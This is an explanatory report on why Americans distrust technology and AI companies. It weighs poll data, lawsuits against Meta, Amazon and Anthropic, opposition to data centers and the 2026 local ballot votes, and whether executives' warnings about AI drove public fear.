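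However, people seem to value the internet but dislike many of the companies that make money from it. The internet did as well as computers in YouGov's survey, at 72%, but only 36% viewed the internet industry positively in Gallup's latest detailed figures, from 2024. Privacy may be one reason for the difference, since a person buys a computer once, whereas many internet companies make money by collecting data on users and selling advertising. That would fit Gallup's explanation of the 2018 drop.

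### Is AI "just the latest iteration"?

Amodei wrote that the causes of the distrust go back decades, which could be true even if distrust of technology companies is newer. Perhaps Americans have long suspected powerful institutions but for a while did not see technology companies that way. Gallup's confidence figures fit that reading fairly well. In 2020, the first year with figures for both, 32% had high confidence in large technology companies and 19% in big business. By 2026 the gap had shrunk from 13 points to three, which is within the margin of error. Americans now seem to see technology companies much like other big companies.

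Anyone who makes this version of the claim has to explain why the exemption lasted so long. Microsoft was already one of the most valuable companies in the world in 2001, when two-thirds of Americans viewed the computer industry positively. Size and power evidently weren't enough to make people suspicious. Whatever did make them suspicious mostly happened after 2015.

AI's ratings look more like those of social media than those of earlier technologies. In YouGov's survey, 26% said that AI had affected their lives negatively, compared with 30% for social media and only 5% for computers. If distrust of AI continues an older distrust of technology, that older distrust is about ten years old. Even between 2001 and 2005, just after the dot-com crash had wiped out many investors' savings, an average of only 22% viewed the internet industry negatively.

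Some people were wary of AI before most had used it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 37% of adults were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. This supports Amodei, since these people can hardly have been reacting to chatbots. But that share had risen to 50% by June 2025, while the share with high confidence in large technology companies fell only from 29% to 24%. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but concern about AI seems to have grown faster than distrust of the companies.

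Opinion of AI has risen as well as fallen, which constant suspicion would not explain. Gallup notes that attitudes in the Bentley-Gallup surveys improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults now believe AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier.

In the Veleonis survey, 54% of registered voters trusted Google most for online search, but only 10% chose it for developing AI responsibly. Google's dominance of search inflates the 54%, and many voters may not know which companies are careful with AI. Still, a company's good reputation in one business does not automatically carry over to AI.

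Distrust of technology companies rose nine points between June 2025 and June 2026, which also suggests a newer cause. Average confidence in Gallup's nine long-running institutions fell by only about one point that year, so a general loss of trust can't explain the rise. AI is the obvious candidate, because opinion of it worsened over the same period, most of all among young adults, who also distrust technology companies the most. But Democrats' anger at technology bosses who courted Trump could have caused some of the rise, and Gallup's question does not separate the two.

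## What grounds do people have for the suspicion?

People have good reason to believe that some large technology companies knowingly put profit ahead of their users. Juries and judges have said so, most emphatically about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. There is much less evidence that the whole industry is plotting against the public.

### Amazon Prime subscriptions

The case closest to Amodei's phrase is the Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Amazon. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of signing up millions of people for Prime, its paid delivery and video service, without their consent, and of knowingly making it difficult to cancel. A jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the two sides settled on the fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

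Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It did not admit wrongdoing (ARY News, *Amazon will pay $2.5 billion to Prime subscribers*). A spokesman told Fortune that Amazon and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025). The two executives the FTC had also sued paid nothing but must comply with the order for three years.

Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that about 35 million customers were owed refunds, which works out at roughly $43 each. Hardly anyone would sue over $43, and many people wouldn't notice it on a bank statement, so a company can profit from this sort of practice for years before a regulator steps in. If the FTC was right, Amazon did more or less what Amodei says people suspect. But Amazon settled before the jury could decide whether it had acted knowingly.

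### Facebook's promises about data

The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with a personality quiz that Facebook allowed a researcher to run on its network. The researcher collected data from as many as 87 million profiles, including those of quiz-takers' friends, and the data went to Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

Meta has been paying for this since 2019. The table combines the settlements listed in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* by Kint (2026), a critic of the company, with an award reported in AP's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

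| Who brought the claim | Amount |
|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | $5 billion |
| Securities and Exchange Commission, over statements to investors | $100 million |
| Facebook users | $725 million |
| Shareholders, against the company's directors | $190 million |
| US states | $459 million |
| New Mexico | $25 billion (Meta says it will appeal) |

New Mexico's claim is the most informative because it went to trial. In September 2026, a jury found that 26 of 29 statements by Meta and its leaders were misleading, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*. The state's lawyers had cited a 2010 article in which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told users, "You have control over how your information is shared." In October, Judge Francis Mathew ruled that the deception was intentional.

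The size of the award is a poor measure of how much anyone suffered. State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, and the jury counted more than 43 million violations, based on the number of people in each statement's audience. The total came to over $219 billion, which Mathew cut to $25 billion. Meta argued that it does not sell user data and that the state had not shown that any consumer was misled. Its chief legal officer called the case an attempt to impose "a tax on speech". The jury rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content.

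Lax rules seem to explain how the data got out, but Mathew's ruling on intent was about what Facebook told its users. There is other evidence that the company was not fully open. In 2018 it promised Congress that it would investigate other apps, but Kint writes that it fought to keep the internal report sealed. The report showed that tens of thousands of developers linked to countries including China, Russia and Iran had been able to access user data.

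### Instagram, Facebook and teenagers

Nine days before Amodei's post, a judge in Santa Fe found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to hold people's attention, including in ways that harm teenagers, and had not adequately disclosed the risks. The ruling, the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), draws heavily on Meta's own documents. In 2022, the company's staff estimated that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Witnesses described an internal report from as early as 2018 that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". In a 2019 document, employees reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, were teenagers.

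These documents are strong evidence that Meta knew about the risks, but how much harm the company caused is harder to establish. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. He used a review of medical studies and a 2023 survey, adjusting for the other influences the survey recorded. But unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time online, and it is difficult to rule this out with a survey from a single year. His estimate covers all social media, and the judge found that Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X share the responsibility with Meta.

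In March, a jury had already ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $375 million for failing to inform young users about the risks. It counted 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. The judge later ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for teenagers' mental health. Geo News' *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury also found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded a young woman $6 million. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so that verdict doesn't imply that either company meant to hurt her.

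The largest settlement came on 26 August. The states accused Meta of designing features that drive compulsive use by children and of lying about the dangers (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) puts the expected payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met. Meta (2026) gives a total of about $18 billion, with Texas among the participants, and says it will pay about 30% of this only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay matching amounts.

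Meta also agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day by default and to block its apps between midnight and 6am, unless a parent agrees otherwise. At the trial, the states confronted the head of Instagram with an internal document on "Take a Break", an earlier, gentler feature he had promoted in public. Only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to The National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026).

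This settlement came 11 days after Amodei's post, so it cannot have caused the attitudes he described, but the allegations were already familiar because the states had sued in 2023. A company may settle because a trial is expensive and risky, so the Santa Fe judge's findings are better evidence of what Meta did than the much larger sum it agreed to pay the other states.

### Anthropic and the pirated books

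Anthropic's own record includes a serious case, though it wronged authors rather than users. In early 2021, soon after the founders left OpenAI, cofounder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books he knew were pirated. That June he took at least five million more from Library Genesis, a pirate library, according to court findings quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case*. The company eventually held more than seven million pirated copies.

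In his *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books in many places but "preferred to steal them" to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". The Authors Guild complains in *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* that other AI companies did the same, and that Zuckerberg approved Meta's use of pirate libraries.

Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, which doesn't require the authors' permission, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026, less than four weeks before Amodei wrote his post. In The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, Anthropic's deputy general counsel stressed the ruling on training and said that more than 91% of the authors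 and publishers covered had claimed their share. Some others opted out and are still suing.

This fits part of the suspicion. People at Anthropic knew that the books were pirated, and they took them because getting them legally was tedious. They don't seem to have wanted to hurt authors, and the case did not concern how the company treats its customers. Amodei called undelivered promises the most accurate criticism of AI companies, but an author who found her novel in the pirate library could reasonably choose the piracy instead.

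### Lawful practices that people resent

Much of what annoys people about technology companies is legal, such as adding AI that they did not ask for. In 2025, Meta added a button for its AI assistant to WhatsApp that users could not remove. That January, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to its household subscriptions for Word and Excel in the United States and raised the price by $3 a month. Subscribers could switch to a cheaper plan without Copilot, but in October the Australian consumer regulator sued Microsoft, accusing it of misleading customers there by hiding that plan.

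Another complaint is that products get worse once people depend on them. The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for this in 2022. In his account, a platform first treats its users well, often at a loss, until leaving would mean losing their friends, files or purchases. It then makes the service worse for users to please advertisers and sellers. Once the advertisers and sellers depend on it too, it worsens their terms and keeps the gains. In January 2024, for example, Amazon started showing advertisements to Prime subscribers, who already paid for its video service, and charged American subscribers another $2.99 a month to remove them.

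This pattern may best explain the word "always" in Amodei's post. Someone who has seen several services follow it can reasonably expect a cheap and helpful chatbot to do the same, even if its maker has done nothing wrong so far. They needn't believe anyone planned it from the start.

Some critics object to how the companies earn their money. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so a design that captures it is the business model working as intended. Limits on particular features would leave that incentive in place.

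People also resent technology that companies sell to governments. Flock Safety makes cameras that photograph passing number plates and use AI to extract data from the pictures. CNBC (2026) reports that critics say police have used the cameras to stalk women and have wrongly accused people of crimes. It also reports that more than 90 cities cancelled, rejected or deactivated the system in the first eight months of 2026. Flock says that it gains about ten new city partnerships for each one it loses, and that the cameras help solve crimes. The opposition to the cameras fits the part of Amodei's claim about governments. Secrecy and fears about electricity bills have caused similar resentment of data centers.

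### The companies' case

Technology companies provide services people value, often for free. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico accepted this even though it ruled against Meta. The judge found that social media helps people keep in touch with friends and family, and helps marginalised people find support they may lack offline. It also helps small businesses reach customers. The judge said a remedy should not make Meta's platforms unworkable or unable to compete.

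Meta's best defence of its slowness to change is that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another, so restrictions work only if rivals adopt them too. The argument has some merit, since 73% of American teenagers used YouTube daily in 2024 and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram. A company that acted alone might lose users without protecting many children. But competition doesn't explain why Meta failed to tell users about the risks, which it could have done whatever TikTok did.

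### Bad conduct or a deliberate scheme?

These cases support a narrower charge than the one in Amodei's post. The findings against Meta and Anthropic show that people did things they knew were harmful or wrong because it was profitable or convenient, but not that anyone set out to hurt users or authors.

A product can become harmful without anyone intending it. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta relied mostly on short experiments and tuned its recommendations to keep people engaged. If hundreds of teams each keep the changes that bring users back, the app may become compulsive. But lack of intent stops being an excuse once managers have read the research on the harm and left the features in place. Narayanan also testified that Meta could have tuned the same algorithms for safety and well-being.

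Users have much the same reason to distrust an indifferent company as a malicious one, because neither can be relied on to mean well. The difference matters more for predicting how companies will respond to fines and competition. An indifferent company should behave better when these make bad conduct unprofitable, whereas one that wanted to exploit people would look for a way round each new rule.

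Judging an industry by its court cases is also risky, because lawsuits focus on the worst conduct and Meta accounts for most of the money in these cases. Few people have reason to think that every technology company behaves like Meta, and most do not seem to think so, since American voters view Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably on balance. The cases also partly count against the suspicion of governments. State attorneys general from both parties brought the claims about teenagers on the public's behalf, although New Mexico took five years to win its judgment over Cambridge Analytica.

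### Jobs lost to AI

Some beliefs probably go further than the evidence. In a survey by Axios and Generation Lab, 27% of young adults said an employer had replaced them or someone they knew with AI. Axios notes that research suggests the actual share of job losses from AI is smaller.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because the 27% is the share of young adults who know someone who lost a job to AI, and many of them can know the same person. If only 0.3% of workers had lost a job to AI, and each young adult knew 100 workers chosen at random, about 26% of young adults would know at least one of those who had. Real friends and colleagues are not a random sample, but the calculation shows that the poll result could be consistent with fairly few job losses.

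The larger problem is that people often cannot tell why a job disappeared. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or replace someone with AI and give another reason. AI executives' own predictions of mass unemployment make it easy to believe an employer who blames AI. Cyrus Beschloss, the head of Generation Lab, thought AI was a convenient "faceless thing" to blame at a time when young people were unhappy about nearly everything, including the economy and both political parties. Even so, 71% of respondents in the same poll said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier.

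## Why do people oppose data centers?

Most opponents of data centers worry about water, electricity bills and what a huge industrial building would do to their community. Distrust of technology companies makes people less willing to believe reassurances about these things, but it probably isn't the main reason opposition grew so fast in 2025 and 2026.

### The scale of the opposition

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including AI models. In the first quarter of 2026, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts the total for all of 2025 at about $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026.

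Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a company that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers. Its staff follow activist groups, officials and social media, and add up the publicly disclosed value of the projects that opponents block or delay. A $10 billion project counts in full even if opponents delay it for only a few months, so the total overstates the money lost. In its first report, which covered two years, the firm counted $18 billion in projects that opponents had blocked and another $46 billion in projects they had delayed (Exponent, 2025).

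Companies have continued to build data centers on a large scale. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined demand of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts of data centers by 2027. This count covers only formal bans, whereas Data Center Watch includes projects that faced lawsuits and protests. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) argues that old power grids and slow grid connections hinder construction far more than local residents do.

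Polls show that data centers are unpopular. In October 2026, 66% of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community, according to a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people in June found that 57% opposed one in their community and 14% were fine with one nearby. Half of Republicans were opposed (Reuters, 2026). Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% opposed construction in their area in June and July, up from 49% in the spring, and 14% supported it.

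The answer choices explain some of the differences between polls. Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did. Gallup gave no such option in March, and its *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed a data center, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports an unusually favorable result from a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners, in which 38% of voters would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, though 49% of the same voters wanted a temporary ban on building more.

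This hostility is new. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that voters' support for building data centers in their area fell from 51% in March 2025 to 36% in December and about 25% in April 2026. In 2023, 69% of voters in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, were comfortable with a new one in their community. The Spokesman-Review describes a striking drop in that share since then.

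### Electricity bills

People give different reasons depending on how pollsters ask. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about one in five mentioned economic costs, including higher bills. But when Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 people what would be on their minds, 59% picked higher energy or water prices, more than picked the environment. Reuters found that 77% worried that AI would make electricity more expensive. Many people evidently share this worry when a pollster raises it, but fewer bring it up themselves.

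American data centers use about 4.4% of the country's electricity, up from 1.9% in 2018, and could use 12% by 2028, according to Fortune. Whether this raises household bills depends mostly on who pays for new power stations and lines.

Suppose a utility has annual fixed costs of $500 million and sells 5 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year. It has to recover $100 on each megawatt-hour, so a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year pays $1,000 towards the fixed costs. A company then asks to buy 800,000 megawatt-hours a year for a data center of roughly 100 megawatts, which Clark and Halsey compare to 90,000 homes.

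| What happens | Fixed costs ($ million a year) | Electricity sold (million MWh) | Household's share ($ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | 500 | 5.0 | 1,000 |
| The grid has room, and new equipment costs $30 million a year | 530 | 5.8 | 914 |
| The utility needs new plants and lines costing $130 million a year | 630 | 5.8 | 1,086 |
| The utility builds them, but the data center never opens | 630 | 5.0 | 1,260 |

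The household gains if the new equipment costs less than $80 million a year, because the data center then pays more than it adds to costs. The last row is the most worrying for households. *No Free Ride*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, explains that utilities plan years ahead and often build for the power a developer reserves, so other customers can end up paying for equipment nobody needs. Third Way wants utilities to charge developers for the capacity they reserve and to penalise those who abandon a project. If a contract made the data center pay the whole $130 million whether or not it opened, the household's share would never rise above $1,000.

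The example leaves out the price of the electricity itself, which a large buyer can push up for everyone in a region when supply is tight. This has happened in PJM, the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. Its independent market monitor estimated that data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year starting June 2025. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew more. Most of the AI boom came after that period, when spare capacity was scarcer, so the fear of higher bills is reasonable in some places but not in others.

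### Water, noise and farmland

Opponents often mention water first. Among people who answered Gallup in their own words, 18% mentioned water, the same share that mentioned energy. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, 32% of likely voters named water or the environment as their main concern, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026).

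American data centers consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. This is about 47 million gallons a day, or roughly 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply. The estimate excludes the water that power stations use to make the data centers' electricity. Even so, data centers are not close to exhausting the country's water, but a large one that cools its computers by evaporating water can strain the supply of a small town or a dry region. Designs that recirculate water or cool with air use much less, but they usually need more electricity. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that most of the state's data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more.

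Noise comes from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from backup diesel generators. Gallup grouped noise with air and water pollution, and 16% of opponents mentioned at least one of the three. The Virginia commission found that the noise was usually too quiet to damage hearing or break local rules, but that it bothered people living nearby because it was constant. Legal noise can still harm people by keeping them awake.

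The loss of farmland mainly affects people who live nearby. About one in five opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned local quality of life, which included traffic and a preference for using the land in other ways. Cleanview, a research firm, counted 1,062 planned projects, according to Reuters. If each took 500 acres of farmland, together they would use about 0.06% of the American total. But the farmland that remains elsewhere doesn't help a family that chose to live beside a field and then saw a data center built on it.

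### Lasting jobs and tax breaks

Opponents often say, correctly, that data centers create few lasting jobs. The Virginia commission estimated that about 1,500 people might work on a typical site at the height of construction and about 50 once it was running. Many Americans seem to know this. In CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), half of respondents expected a data center to bring short-term jobs, and far fewer expected long-term ones.

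Tax breaks add to the resentment, because they make it look as though residents are paying for something they didn't want. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) asked people to choose between two statements. 49% agreed that data centers often get large tax breaks and bring burdens without enough financial relief, while 16% agreed that they generate tax revenue that pays for schools and roads. Climate Power is a campaign group, and the first statement combines several complaints, but respondents could say they were unsure, and 35% did.

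Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, at least part of which the state would otherwise have collected. The county that hosts a data center can still collect property tax on the building and its computers, so its residents may gain while taxpayers elsewhere in the state lose.

### Confidentiality agreements

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before revealing their plans to them. The officials may then learn months before residents do which company wants to build and how much power and water it needs. NBC News reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states in 2025 and found that officials had signed such agreements for most of them. Companies want secrecy partly because landowners will raise the price if they learn that Amazon is the buyer, and partly because rivals could learn their plans.

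Pollsters rarely list secrecy among the reasons to oppose a data center, so it is hard to know how many people care about it, but it comes up in interviews. Loren Smith, a retired Republican in South Bend, Indiana, complained to Reuters that politicians were "being very secretive" about the tax breaks they offered. Secrecy is the complaint about data centers that comes closest to Amodei's phrase. Many people who find out that their council has been negotiating in private with an unnamed company will think "cooking up some new way to screw them over" is a fair description, even if the deal is a good one.

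A dispute over a proposed data center near Tucson, Arizona, involved both secrecy and water. In June 2025, the Pima County supervisors voted 3-2 to sell and rezone 290 acres outside the city for the development, called Project Blue. County officials had signed confidentiality agreements and would not name the company that planned to use the site. In July, the news site Arizona Luminaria used a 2023 county memo to identify the company as Amazon.

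The developer, Beale Infrastructure, needed Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water. Beale offered to pay for a pipeline carrying treated wastewater, but the first buildings would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready. Residents of the desert city packed the public meetings, and on 6 August the council voted unanimously against annexation. Beale then redesigned the project to use air cooling and kept it outside the city limits. Clark and Halsey report that Amazon left the project over cooling water. In December, state regulators approved a contract for the project's electricity, and it went ahead without the city's water.

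### Dislike of AI

Some people oppose data centers because they object to AI itself. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* reports that 14% of opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned dislike or distrust of AI, and 12% were worried about AI replacing workers. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 18% said their main concern was a general distrust or dislike of AI.

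These shares are fairly small, and Annenberg's results suggest that dislike of AI did not turn people against data centers in 2026. Opposition rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Frequent AI users were much less gloomy about AI than non-users, but 60% of them opposed a local data center, about the same as the 64% of non-users. Change Research also asked about data centers with and without mentioning AI, and local support hardly differed.

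### Does distrust explain the opposition?

Disliking AI is different from distrusting the companies that build it. Several researchers think this distrust matters more to the opposition than residents' stated complaints about water or noise. Milltown Partners concluded that opposition came from "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness" rather than from living nearby (quoted in Redmond Channel Partner, 2026). Only 8% of the opponents in its survey knew of a data center near their home, so few of them were reacting to a building they could see or hear. But someone 50 miles away can still worry about electricity bills.

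Researchers at the University of Virginia tested the idea with a randomised experiment. They asked people about a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and compared the reasons for their answers. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but judged the AI industry as a whole when asked about a data center.

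Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a November 2025 YouGov survey he designed, which asked 1,000 Americans about a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse. He said in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) that people judged data centers the same way as other big industrial projects. Their expectations about local quality of life predicted their support nearly three times as well as anything else he measured, including electricity prices. That result is less informative than it sounds, because people who expect a project to make their town worse to live in have more or less already decided to oppose it. The two studies were also at least seven months apart, and many people changed their minds about data centers in that time, so each may have been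 right when it was done.

If people mainly feared the local costs, a guarantee against them should win many over. The Rainey Center, a think tank, tested arguments for data centers on voters. It reports that 42% became more supportive on hearing that a project could bring grid upgrades, and that a promise to protect customers from higher bills also helped. But only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough, while 61% wanted it in law. People who are asked whether an argument makes them more supportive tend to say yes, so the 42% result may not last. The gap between 15% and 61% is better evidence of distrust, because the promise is the same and only its enforcement differs.

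Rules for AI itself also change some minds. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) found that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would keep out the same one with safety rules attached. Safety rules do nothing about water or noise, so the local effects of data centers cannot be the only reason people oppose them. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, however, and the first version of the question states that there would be no rules, which gives people an extra reason to say no.

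People's views of a data center can also depend on who is behind it. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that views in a POLITICO poll swung noticeably when the question linked data centers to Donald Trump. That may reflect party loyalty more than trust in an industry. A better test of trust would offer everyone the same data center with the same guarantees, but tell half of them that the developer is a technology company and the other half that it is a local utility. There is reason to expect a difference, because the research company Escalent found that data center companies were among the least credible voices on the subject and that people trusted utilities significantly more.

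Money seems to persuade many opponents. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% wanted more than $1 million. People who named smaller sums seem to be weighing costs and benefits, while those who wanted more than $1 million sound more like they object on principle. But the rebate was hypothetical, so respondents could exaggerate without losing a real offer.

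The timing is the best argument against distrust as the main cause. Support for local data centers fell by about half between March 2025 and April 2026. Few Americans had high confidence in large technology companies even before then, and that share fell much less steeply. If distrust were enough to make people oppose data centers, most Americans would already have opposed them in early 2025. More likely, distrust had little effect until people started hearing about bills and water, and then it made them readier to believe the bad news and doubt the companies' denials.

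### What supporters say

Supporters mostly point to the local economy. Gallup found that 55% of those in favour mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), a survey of 8,512 adults in January, found that Americans overall were more positive than negative about the effect on local jobs and tax revenue, but not about the effect on the environment, energy costs or the quality of life nearby.

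Construction unions have good reasons to want data centers built. Electricians, plumbers and pipefitters earn far more on data centers than on other projects, according to Computing Infrastructure's pro-data-center blog post *How to Rebrand Data Centers*. The complaint that the jobs are temporary matters less to electricians, who move from site to site anyway and only need another project to follow.

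Data centers can supply a large share of a local government's tax revenue. In the parts of Virginia where the industry is best established, the audit commission found that they supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. The county at the top of that range can pay for schools and roads with money it would otherwise have to raise from homeowners. A town that waives most of the property tax to attract a developer will receive little of this revenue.

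Some towns push for data centers. In 2026, Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it because the town of Jay wanted a data center at its closed paper mill, according to another Caltech report. Without a data center, Jay would be left with an empty mill, whereas a farming town may keep its fields.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted new limits or requirements won 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. Other counts range up to 46 measures because trackers disagree about which ones to include.

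Ohio had about half of the measures. Two of its cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted for outright bans, by 76% and 77%, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) calls the Kansas proposals some of the most restrictive. One of them banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it. About 330 typical American households use that much water, at about 300 gallons a day each.

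Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures chose to restrict data centers. This is a larger share than in most national polls, but the places that voted were not typical. More than half of the measures reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, which require an organised local campaign. The result is still impressive if the campaign group Data Center Resistance is right that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

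Data centers were also an issue in bigger races. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45%. Gina Hinojosa, who wants an immediate moratorium, won the governorship of Texas, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. It is hard to know how many votes the issue changed, because a person can call several issues major, and in the New York Times/Siena poll two months earlier, most voters cared more about the economy and foreign policy.

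State legislatures had done less. Lawmakers filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centers that year. But most legislatures were not in session in November, so local voters made the decisions that month.

Many of the new limits are narrower than a ban. A typical measure caps a data center's power demand at 25 megawatts or stops approvals for 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have permission. Companies that own finished data centers may profit, because they can charge higher rents when they have fewer new competitors.

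## Did warnings about AI's dangers turn the public against it?

Warnings about AI have probably made some people more afraid of it, but they don't seem to be the main reason so many Americans view it badly. About three-quarters of Americans expected AI to cut jobs before Amodei made his best-known prediction about unemployment. In experiments, reading a warning made people somewhat more worried. The main experiments did not measure whether it also made them trust AI companies less, which matters most for Amodei's claim.

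### The case against the executives

Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were helping the campaigns against data centers. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman argues more broadly that people fear AI will do terrible things because the companies selling it told them it would. His main example is a May 2025 interview with Axios in which Amodei said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years.

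Krugman thinks the motive was money. He says executives wanted to impress Wall Street and make other businesses fear being left behind if they didn't adopt AI, and realised only later that the public was listening too. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) similarly argues that describing AI as immensely powerful helps with fundraising, because it suggests that only a few companies can build it safely, but frightens consumers. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told The Wall Street Journal that the industry can't announce that all white-collar jobs are gone and AI might be a weapon, and then use all the power for data centers.

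The claim about motive is hard to test. Amodei has since softened his prediction. *Dario Amodei Akui Dunia Dilanda Krisis Kepercayaan AI, Industri Dituntut Buktikan Manfaatnya* (JawaPos, 2026), an Indonesian report, quotes him telling Fortune in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% can grow to fill the person's whole working day. Ma points out that Sam Altman of OpenAI also changed his tone, as both companies prepared to sell shares. Krugman attributes the change to fear of a backlash. But if Amodei had made his prediction more extreme before the share sale, Krugman could have called that an attempt to impress investors, so his theory fits either behaviour. Amodei was also writing about AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, though money may still have influenced how he talked about jobs.

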